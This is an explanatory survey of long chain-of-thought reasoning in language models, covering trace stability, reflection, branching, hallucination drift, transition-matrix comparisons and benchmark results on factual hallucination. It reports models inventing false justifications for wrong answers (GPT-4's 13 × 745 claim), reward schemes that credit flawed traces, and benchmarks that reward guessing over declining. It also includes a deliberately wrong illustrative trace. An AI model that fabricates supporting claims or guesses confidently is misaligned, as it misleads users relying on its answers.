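# Long chain-of-thought reasoning in language models: stability, self-reflection, branching and hallucination drift

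## What is a long chain of thought, and what would make one stable?

A long chain of thought is an extended written sequence of reasoning steps, including checks and changes of approach, that a language model produces before its final answer. The text from one run of the model is called a trace. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, and their traces can run to thousands of words. The extra writing has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, but it also leaves more room for mistakes. If a trace contains a false statement near the start, the final answer may depend on it. Researchers studying the stability of long reasoning examine what keeps a trace on course, and whether checking and trying alternatives removes such mistakes or spreads them.

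### How a language model writes

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In symbols, if x is the question and y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ are the tokens written so far, the next token comes from the distribution p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). The pick usually involves chance, so the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. A setting called temperature controls the amount of chance. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often.

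Everything to the right of the bar in that formula is input, including the question and every statement the model has already written. The procedure never deletes a statement, so each one stays in the input for every later calculation. If the model writes that a statement was wrong, the input then contains both the statement and its retraction.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave an early demonstration that a model can make a false claim to justify a wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime, then claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685, and 9677 is prime.) In a separate session, the model correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. The researchers hypothesise that training favours continuations that fit the text so far, so a wrong first word leads to a false justification.

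### From prompting to reasoning models

GPT-4 had answered first and explained afterwards. An obvious remedy is to reverse the order, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already shown to help in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Before each new question, they placed eight solved problems with the intermediate steps written out. One test question described a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought six more. After examples that gave only answers, the model answered 27. After examples with written steps, it subtracted, added and arrived at 9. The method more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. It did not help models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which produced fluent but illogical chains.

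Two control experiments narrowed down the cause of the gain. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. In both, the model performed about as well as it did with ordinary prompting, so the gain seems to depend on the content of the steps and their position before the answer.

*Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, formally distinguishes short chains of thought from long ones. A short chain is a series of statements n₁ → n₂ → … → nₖ in which k stays below a small bound, each statement leads only to the next, and none recurs. A long chain relaxes all three conditions. The bound on k is far larger, which allows more deep reasoning, meaning steps that extend the argument by a non-trivial inference. A statement may lead to several continuations, which allows branching, where the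 model opens an alternative hypothesis or solution path within the trace. The chain may also return to an earlier statement, which allows self-reflection, a step in which the model checks, re-examines or revises its earlier reasoning. Before long chains, branching required an external search structure and revision required repeated calls to the model (*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, 2026). A reasoning model does both in one continuous output.

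The first prominent reasoning model was o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits large-scale reinforcement learning for o1's performance, but the company published neither the chains nor the training recipe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, let anyone read its chains, and described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

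All such models begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate selected responses to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. DeepSeek used a program to check whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known solution, or whether a piece of code passed its tests, and based rewards on the results. It also used a reward for the format of the response.

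For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and each response received the score

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is its own reward. Suppose that all 16 follow the format and four reach the right answer. Each of those four then scores about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. The score applies to the response as a whole. A trace that contains a false step and still lands on the right answer earns exactly as much as a flawless one, a point worth keeping in mind when asking what this kind of training can teach.

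R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 trained with reinforcement learning alone, improved its single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer during training, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often, although DeepSeek had not explicitly taught it to. The released R1 went through four stages of training: fine-tuning on thousands of example chains, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and more reinforcement learning. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, caution that DeepSeek filtered its example chains and had people correct some of them. Some of R1's human-sounding habits may therefore come from this editing.

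DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's output, a process called distillation. The smaller models are built on the Qwen and Llama families and have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Many experiments on long reasoning use these distilled models.

### An example trace

Suppose a model is asked, "Add up the prime numbers between 80 and 100. Is the total itself prime?" The primes are 83, 89 and 97, and their sum is 269, which is prime, so the correct answer is yes. The invented trace below ends with the answer no.

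| Step | Text of the trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the primes between 80 and 100, then their sum, then whether the sum is prime. | Restating the problem |
| 2 | Even numbers this large are never prime, so only the ten odd numbers from 81 to 99 matter. | Deep reasoning |
| 3 | 81, 87, 93 and 99 are multiples of 3, and 85 and 95 are multiples of 5. That leaves 83, 89, 91 and 97. | Deep reasoning |
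| 4 | None of these four has any smaller factor except 1, so all four are prime. | Hallucination (91 = 7 × 13) |
| 5 | 83 + 89 + 91 + 97 = 360. | Calculation that builds on step 4 |
| 6 | 360 ends in 0, so 10 divides it. The total is not prime. | Deep reasoning that builds on step 4; candidate answer |
| 7 | Wait, let me check the sum. 83 + 97 = 180 and 89 + 91 = 180, which makes 360. | Self-reflection |
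| 8 | Alternatively, all ten odd numbers add up to 900, and the six I removed add up to 540. 900 − 540 = 360. | Branching; also builds on step 4 |
| 9 | Both methods agree, so 360 is right. | Self-reflection |
| 10 | The answer is no. | Final answer |

A candidate answer is one the model states in the trace before it commits to a final answer; here it appears in step 6. The arithmetic in steps 5, 7 and 8 is correct, but the check in step 7 tests only the addition, not the list of primes. The alternative method in step 8 removes the same six numbers, so it also keeps 91, although dividing by 7 would have exposed the error. The agreement between the two steps makes the wrong total look better supported.

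Real traces contain the same elements but are much longer. Marjanović and colleagues reproduce one in which R1 was asked to count the ways of seating eight people at a round table with three of them together. R1 found the correct answer, 720, early on, then got 240 with another approach, and many cycles later had reached 480.

### Hallucination, slips and drift

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or has no support in the problem, the sources or the earlier steps. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations more narrowly, as plausible falsehoods, and distinguishes between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. The broader definition suits long reasoning better, because a step can also go wrong by presenting as fact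 something that has not been established in the trace, even if it later proves true.

Hallucination drift is the process in which later steps build on a hallucinated statement, so that the trace moves further from what is true or supported. The example drifts from step 4 onwards. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a study of AI systems that search for material and write research reports, represents this dependence between steps as a graph, with an arrow from hallucination A to a later error B if B derives from A or relies on it. If step 3 had also said that 81 is the square of 8, that would have been an isolated hallucination with no such arrows, because no later step would have used it.

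Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, turn this distinction into two labels. A step-level label records whether the current step introduces something false or unsupported. A prefix-level label records whether false premises have influenced the trace up to that point. Step 5 in the example would be clean at the step level but not at the prefix level. In traces from a distilled DeepSeek model, about 14% of steps were labeled hallucinated at the step level and about 28% at the prefix level. So at least roughly one step in seven added nothing false but continued reasoning that had already gone wrong. These figures are approximate because another language model assigned the labels, using information about whether the final answer was correct, and human experts reviewed only a sample.

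Drift is also different from unfaithfulness, the term Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) use in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* when the written chain diverges from the model's internal computation. An unfaithful trace may contain only true statements, while a drifting trace may accurately record how the model reached a wrong answer.

### Three senses of stability

Researchers use "stable" for at least three properties, often without specifying which. Trace stability means that a single trace stays consistent and on course. Answer stability means that repeated runs on the same question agree. Learning stability means that training reliably produces long reasoning that works. *The Molecular Structure of Thought* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026), which compares the links between reasoning steps to chemical bonds, is largely concerned with learning stability. *Mapping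 the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues) lists unsupported premises and sensitivity to prompt wording together as "unstable behaviors", although the first is a defect within a trace and the second is a difference between runs.

We distinguish these senses of stability because a model can have one without another. A model that overlooks the factors of 91 in every run will answer no every time. Its answers are perfectly stable, but every trace drifts. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) posed questions about internet technical standards and kept a hallucinated case only if repeated runs agreed closely and the standards contradicted the answer. For questions built on correct facts, 439 of 702 generated cases passed this filter, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer is true.

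Wrong answers can also be unstable. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 descends from, for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates.

Now suppose the model tests 91 for divisibility by 7 in six runs out of ten and otherwise works correctly. Six traces are stable, but the answers split six to four. R1-Zero's answers also varied, even though its training clearly succeeded. It scored 77.9% on single attempts and 86.7% when the most common answer among 16 attempts was used. A vote can change the result only if the attempts disagree, so successful training had not made the answers fully stable. Sound traces don't guarantee successful learning either. Chen and colleagues report that models often fail to learn effective long reasoning by imitating human solutions.

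### Which traces researchers can read

Testing for drift requires the full text of a trace, which several commercial developers do not provide. Anthropic states in its documentation for the Claude models that the visible text is a summary, "never the raw chain of thought". According to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), from the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return summaries. A summary may omit the step where a trace went wrong or the retraction that corrected it.

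Most studies therefore rely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These models trail the strongest commercial systems, and those studied are often small. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) examines distilled versions of R1 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, while R1 itself has 671 billion. The three models that Lu, Pan and colleagues probed for hallucinated steps had 7 or 8 billion, and only the distilled DeepSeek model had received reasoning training. Drift rates in small models are a poor guide to drift rates in the best current systems, even if the mechanism is the same.

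## What are long reasoning traces made of, and do different models share a pattern?

Because two models can solve the same problem in very different words, researchers usually compare their traces by cutting each one into steps, labelling each step by what it does, and counting how often one kind of step follows another in a table called a transition matrix. Chen and colleagues found very similar matrices for several strong reasoning models, and took this as evidence of a common structure that holds good reasoning together. The strength of this evidence depends on how they cut, labelled and compared the traces.

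### From text to transition matrix

Take the invented trace about the primes between 80 and 100, in which a model treats 91 as prime. Chen and colleagues use four labels: deep reasoning, self-reflection, branching (which they call self-exploration) and "normal operation", which covers routine steps such as calculating or restating the question. Under this scheme, the ten steps are routine, deep, deep, deep, routine, deep, reflection, branching, reflection and routine. Ten steps contain nine transitions, and dividing each count by the total for its row gives this matrix:

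| Current step | Next: routine | Next: deep | Next: reflection | Next: branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Deep reasoning | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Self-reflection | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Branching | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The probability that label b′ follows label b is P(b′ | b) = n(b → b′) / Σ_c n(b → c), where n(b → b′) is the number of times b′ follows b. In practice the counts come from thousands of traces.

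Now suppose the model correctly treats 91 as divisible by 7. Step 4 then leaves three primes, step 5 gives a total of 269, and in step 6 the model concludes that 269 is prime. The checks and the final answer follow as before, but the answer is now yes instead of no. The hallucination is gone, yet all ten labels, and therefore the matrix, can stay the same. Chen and colleagues designed the labelling this way, with instructions to ignore whether a step is correct. A transition matrix describes how a model goes about a problem, so a false premise may not change it.

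Where a trace is cut into steps also affects the numbers. Chen and colleagues cut at line breaks and full stops, but Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's line breaks do not consistently separate one thought from the next. If a program split each of the four deep steps above in two, the share of deep steps followed by another deep step would rise from 50% to 75%, with no change to the text.

Researchers also choose how many labels to use. For *TRACES* (2026), a study of when to stop a trace early, researchers asked a language model to propose labels for sampled steps and merged the proposals by hand into 13 or 14 types. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) instead takes its labels from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied recordings of people talking through mathematics problems. It finds that the most common moves between different labels are from reading the problem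 to analysing it, from planning to carrying out the plan, and from exploring to analysing. It is even more common for a step to be followed by another of the same kind.

### The molecular account

Chen and colleagues base their hypothesis on an analogy with large molecules. In a protein, covalent bonds join atoms into a long chain. Much weaker hydrogen bonds help hold the chain in its folded shape. Van der Waals forces are weaker still and act between atoms that are close together.

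Deep reasoning corresponds to covalent bonds. Each step justifies the next, so if one link breaks, the later steps lose their support. Self-reflection corresponds to hydrogen bonds, because a later step can test an earlier one. For example, step 100 might revise a premise from step 10. Chen and colleagues write that these long-range links "constrain drift and hallucination". Branching corresponds to van der Waals forces, because it connects distant ideas without committing the model to them. A good trace needs all three in suitable proportions, since too much branching fragments the reasoning and too much deep reasoning makes it rigid.

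The claim about drift is plausible, but this paper does not test it. The experiments measure accuracy on mathematics problems, distances between steps in embedding space, attention inside the model, and entropy. They do not count false statements or check whether reflection removes them.

The matrices cannot fill this gap because they record only moves between neighbouring steps. If step 100 tests a premise from step 10, the matrix records the move from step 99 to step 100, but not the link back to step 10 that is supposed to stabilise the reasoning. In the primes example, the matrix shows two acts of reflection, but neither goes back to the false claim in step 4.

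### How Chen and colleagues labelled and compared traces

The traces are responses to math, programming and science questions from OpenThoughts-3, a public dataset. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without special training in long reasoning, labeled each step, given the step before it. Its labels had a macro-F1 above 0.85 when compared with human labels on 200 examples. F1 combines precision, the share of steps given a label that were labeled correctly, with recall, the share of steps that should have a label that received it. Macro-F1 averages F1 across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

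That is good agreement, but 200 examples provide little evidence about rare labels. If 5% of them were reflection, the score for reflection would be based on about ten steps.

Many steps also serve two purposes. When neither dominates, the instructions give priority to reflection, then branching, then deep reasoning, and finally routine work. A step such as "Wait, maybe the other formula works better" can therefore count as reflection even though it also starts a new approach. This rule raises the share of reflection, and it can make a model that reflects and branches look the same as one that only reflects.

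To compare two models, Chen and colleagues write the entries of each matrix as a list and compute the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(qᵢ − q̄) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²],

where pᵢ and qᵢ are matching entries and p̄ and q̄ are the averages of the two lists. A value of 1 means that the entries rise and fall together in a perfectly straight-line relationship. With more than 2,000 examples, the correlations between DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's QwQ-32B exceeded 0.9. Matrices from samples of different sizes correlated above 0.95, so the estimates are precise. Precision does not make the models alike, however.

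The paper is also inconsistent about which models it used. Its appendix on trace generation lists o1 in place of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI never published o1's chains of thought, so a matrix for o1 would have to describe a summary or a final response. The model was more likely gpt-oss-120b, since its reasoning is open to inspection and the paper uses it in other experiments.

### What a correlation above 0.9 can hide

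Suppose that in both model A and model B, 60% of steps are routine and 10% are branching. The other 30% is split into 25% deep reasoning and 5% reflection in model A, and 20% deep reasoning and 10% reflection in model B. Model B reflects twice as often, which should matter a great deal if reflection is what constrains drift.

Each list averages 25. The deviations from that average are 35, 0, −20 and −15 for model A, and 35, −5, −15 and −15 for model B. The products of the paired deviations add up to 1,750, and the squared deviations add up to 1,850 for model A and 1,700 for model B. So r = 1,750 / √(1,850 × 1,700), or about 0.99. Routine steps alone contribute 1,225 of the 1,750, and the doubling of reflection has little effect on r.

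A full transition matrix may not solve the problem. If a step's label does not depend on the step before, every row of the matrix repeats the overall share of each label, and the two matrices again correlate at 0.99. Runs of similar steps can raise the correlation further by giving every model high values on the diagonal.

Chen and colleagues also report p < 0.001 for their correlations, but this is strong evidence only that the true correlations aren't zero. With four labels, the matrix has 16 entries, so any correlation above about 0.74 would reach that significance level by the standard test.

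Real models show the same effect. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collected responses from 15 models to 100 olympiad-level problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the 410,991 sentences into eight categories based on Schoenfeld's work. Applying the correlation formula to the published share of text in each category gives 0.90 for R1 and GPT-4o, although GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. R1 spent 9.2% of its tokens on exploring, compared with 2.6% for GPT-4o, and wrote about 13 times as much. These are shares of text, not transitions, but they show how easily models that work very differently can have a correlation this high.

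Chen and colleagues' own training results also support this. Traces from R1 and gpt-oss-120b correlate at up to 0.95, yet some models perform more than 10% worse after training on R1's traces. A more informative comparison would report the difference for each label and include a control, such as a non-reasoning model or traces with shuffled steps.

### One labelling scheme across many models

Comparisons that apply one scheme to many models find similarities, at least on hard mathematics. The table gives some of Li and colleagues' results as percentages of each model's tokens.

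| Model | Analysing | Carrying out | Exploring | Verifying | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8 | 36.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 9,250 |
| R1 distilled into a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | 26.9 | 34.4 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 9,897 |
| QwQ-32B | 24.5 | 35.7 | 14.0 | 11.1 | 12,504 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 25.6 | 36.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 12,931 |
| Qwen3-32B, non-reasoning mode | 13.0 | 65.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 2,649 |
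| GPT-4o | 22.7 | 40.8 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 690 |

The two rows for Qwen3-32B give the most informative comparison because they come from the same model in two modes. In reasoning mode it wrote about five times as much, and the share of exploring rose from 1% to nearly 12%. Reasoning models also work in a similar order. Reading and analysis are most common near the start, calculation and other execution peak in the middle, and verification increases towards the end. Reasoning models repeatedly alternate between exploring and commenting on their progress, whereas the other models mostly move straight towards carrying out a solution.

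GPT-5's labels matched human labels for 86% of the 7,067 sentences in a test set, so labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain gaps of this size. The resemblance between reasoning models is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the seven with readable traces are distilled from R1. Their similarity shows that distillation can transfer a way of working, but it doesn't show that separate training runs converge on one.

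The resemblance also depends on the problems. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with four models on 50 school-level problems from GSM8K. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode used 56% of its tokens for verifying, while R1 used 8%. The correlation between the two models' shares was 0.99 on the olympiad problems but only 0.02 on these. Fifty problems are a small sample, but this is a very large change for a supposedly stable structure. Hard problems may require any model that can solve them to divide its tokens in a similar way, while easy ones may leave more room for each model's own tendencies.

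Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which also process images, and used GPT-4o to record whether each of nine behaviours occurred anywhere in a trace. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of responses from reasoning models and 3–15% of responses from the others. The ranges were 22–52% and 4–18% for testing hypotheses, and 25–85% and 4–28% for expressing uncertainty. These gaps held in all seven model families, but planning was about equally common in both groups on two of the text benchmarks. Length probably accounts for some of the difference, because a longer trace has more chances to contain any given behaviour.

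Broad labels tend to show what models have in common. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) instead uses a language model to compare two traces side by side and find behaviours that help identify which model wrote each one. Any claim that models share a structure is therefore relative to a particular set of labels.

### Patterns larger than a pair of steps

Marjanović and colleagues divided R1's traces into larger units. They developed the categories by hand and used GPT-4o to apply them to 400 traces from four kinds of task. R1 first defines the problem. In the "bloom cycle", it divides the problem into parts and reaches a first candidate answer. In the "reconstruction cycles" that follow, it reconsiders an assumption or tries another approach, and finally it commits to an answer. The lengths of the problem definition and the final decision vary little between tasks, and most of the difference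 in trace length comes from the reconstruction cycles.

One of the problems asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 gets the right answer, three, in its bloom cycle. It then reconsiders three times what "half that much" refers to, and gets the same answer each time. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination. A transition matrix would show some reflection and branching, but not that R1 kept reconsidering a question it had already answered.

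Longer reconstruction cycles, which are more common early on, usually try a new approach and follow it through. Shorter ones tend to revisit an old approach or abandon a new one halfway. On harder mathematics problems, R1 also repeats more of its own text word for word. This repetition matters for the molecular account, which treats reflection as a link that adds support, because a repeated check adds little if it rests on the same reading of the problem.

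Marjanović and colleagues later examined two other models, in work they describe as preliminary. A large version of Qwen3 went through the same stages as R1, but gpt-oss-120b wrote much shorter traces without the reconstruction cycles. This seems to conflict with the idea that R1 and gpt-oss-120b share one structure, but both findings could be correct. Converting counts into percentages removes the length of a trace, so two checks in twenty steps look the same as a hundred checks in a thousand. The studies also used different problems, and users can set gpt-oss to reason more or less.

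Another option is to pool hundreds of traces that one model writes for a single problem. A program merges sentences with the same meaning into one node, so each trace becomes a path through a shared graph. For the primes question, "91 is prime" and "7 divides 91" would be separate nodes, and researchers could count how many paths from each one end in the right answer. A pooled graph keeps the sentences' content, which a transition matrix discards. The merging is its weak point, because if the program only requires each sentence to resemble its nearest neighbour, a series of small differences can put contradictory statements in the same node.

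All of these descriptions assume that the model wrote the text in the order it appears. Many diffusion language models instead start with blank positions and fill them in over several passes, not necessarily from left to right, so the last line of a solution may be in place before the middle. A transition matrix can still describe the order of steps in the finished text, but that order no longer shows what the model had already written when it produced a step.

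### Can a wrong trace look well built?

Nyandwi and colleagues' results give limited support to the idea that bad traces can be recognised because they lack the structure that good ones share. Among the text-only traces, those that expressed uncertainty were 14 percentage points less likely to be correct than the rest. This may be partly because models express more doubt on harder questions. When the researchers compared eight traces for each question, all from one small reasoning model, the difference almost disappeared.

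In traces from text-only models, confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was one of the strongest signs of success. Of the traces with this label, 99.6% were correct, compared with 20% of those without it. But GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it assigned the labels, which probably inflates the gap. A monitor without the answer would judge traces much less reliably.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared about 192,000 traces from 18 models with 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud, using 28 categories from cognitive science. The models showed nearly every element of human reasoning, but most often began to build a solution before working out what the problem involved. When people went wrong, their reasoning became incoherent and they commented more on the limits of their own knowledge.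 The models' incorrect traces remained highly coherent, so readers who judge reasoning by its flow are less likely to notice a model's mistakes than a person's.

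## Do reasoning models hallucinate more than models that answer directly?

Whether reasoning models hallucinate more depends on the model and on what the test counts. Models usually answer more factual questions correctly with thinking mode on than with it off. But longer thinking can also lead a model to attempt questions it would otherwise have declined, and many of those answers are false. A benchmark that reports only correct answers shows the improvement but not the additional false answers.

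### Deriving a result and recalling a fact

A model that has wrongly called 91 prime can find the mistake by dividing by 7. Extra reasoning steps can help because the answer follows from the question and the rules of arithmetic. But no calculation produces a person's date of birth, so to answer correctly, the model must have stored it during training.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, call such items arbitrary facts and argue that they set a limit on what thinking can achieve. For a given question, let A be the correct answer, M the trained model and Y whatever the model writes, after any amount of thinking. Y depends on A only through M, so

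I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; M),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the date is not in M, a thousand tokens of reasoning cannot put it there, although they may produce a convincing guess.

This is a ceiling, and models often fall well short of it because they fail to recall facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the shortfall with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it, without thinking, after reading the article text that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, two of them in the reverse direction. (One question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk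 club.)

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts it had not stored. Some of that 20% may be educated guesses, or facts that the storage test missed. Thinking helped most with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on facts from rarely visited pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones.

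### Why thinking helps with recall

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched thinking on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. Thinking helped all three models on both sets of questions. It helped no more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts is probably not the main reason thinking helps.

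Some of the gain does not depend on what the model writes. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short factual questions, accuracy was 20.6% with thinking off, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with a real trace. Wei and colleagues found no such benefit from a row of dots in 2022, but their models had not been trained to reason at length. More than about 2,000 tokens of filler made performance worse.

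The content of the trace also affects accuracy. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. It also answered correctly with thinking off when it was given that list with the answer removed. Recalling related facts seems to make the answer easier to recall, although traces that contained a false fact ended in a right answer less often.

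Reasoning models do not make full use of reasoning to recall facts by default. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on trivia questions and found that they recalled more when told to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning on recall questions also improved their access to stored facts.

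All three studies of recall focus on whether models get more answers right, and they provide little evidence about refusals. Calderon and colleagues leave refusals out of the score, and their models rarely declined to answer anyway. Whether thinking also produces more false answers is a separate question that depends on how a test treats "I don't know".

### Right answers, wrong answers and refusals

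SimpleQA, the most common benchmark in this debate, has 4,326 short questions that its creators chose because GPT-4 found them difficult. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions with a correct answer, and the hallucination rate is usually the share of all questions with an incorrect one. Both can rise together. Suppose a developer gives 100 questions to an old model and a new one:

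| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Share of attempts that are wrong | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% | 30 |
| New | 50 | 30 | 20 | 37.5% | 20 |

The new model is ten points more accurate and gives three times as many false answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks encourage guessing because they score a refusal as zero, the same as an error.

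### DeepSeek-R1 and o3

In 2025 two developers seemed to report opposite results. DeepSeek reported that R1 did better on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, ran the test themselves and measured 28.5% for R1 and 23.8% for V3. Then in April 2025 OpenAI published the system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for o3 and o4-mini, which showed that o3 hallucinated more than o1. The card gives results for SimpleQA and for PersonQA, a set of questions about people:

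| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

The last column is 100% minus the other two, and is probably the share of questions the model declined. On PersonQA, o3 answered far more questions than o1. Its share of right answers was 12 points higher, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. This fits OpenAI's description that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", although the company said it needed more research to understand the cause.

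The share of attempts that were wrong also rose, from about 25% for o1 to 36% for o3. Even with the same knowledge as o1, o3 would have a higher error rate if it answered the low-confidence questions that o1 declined.

The two reports are therefore compatible. Accuracy rose in both, and the R1 figure does not separate false answers from refusals in the other 71.5% of responses. The o3 result is also poor evidence about whether reasoning itself increases hallucination, because it compares o3 with o1, which is also a reasoning model. Outsiders cannot easily investigate further, because PersonQA is internal to OpenAI, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, could find no more details about it.

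### Does longer thinking produce more false answers?

Zhao and colleagues varied how long each of 14 models reasoned. Depending on the model, they changed an effort setting or a token budget, or added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. They told most of the models to answer only if sure.

More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort, but its accuracy barely changed. False answers often increased. On SimpleQA, the hallucination rate rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Zhao and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b's answers at different levels of effort and found that 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had declined at lower effort.

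Two models, Grok-3 mini and a distilled version of R1, instead gave fewer false answers after longer thinking. But in about nine out of ten of the SimpleQA cases where a false answer disappeared, the model had declined to answer rather than found the right answer. So whether false answers rose or fell, longer thinking mainly changed how willing the models were to answer.

These results are compatible with a benefit from switching thinking on, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They found that more thinking adds little once the mode is on. Gemini 2.5 shows both effects. Its SimpleQA accuracy rose by more than six points as the thinking budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then stopped improving.

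### Does the training recipe matter?

Yao and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models with counterparts that answer directly, and grouped them by training recipe. They tested the models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, which has 17,944 easier questions, and had Qwen3-32B judge the answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the direct-answering model first.

| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
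|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
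| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-14B → distilled R1 | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → distilled R1 | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → distilled R1 | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → distilled R1 | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
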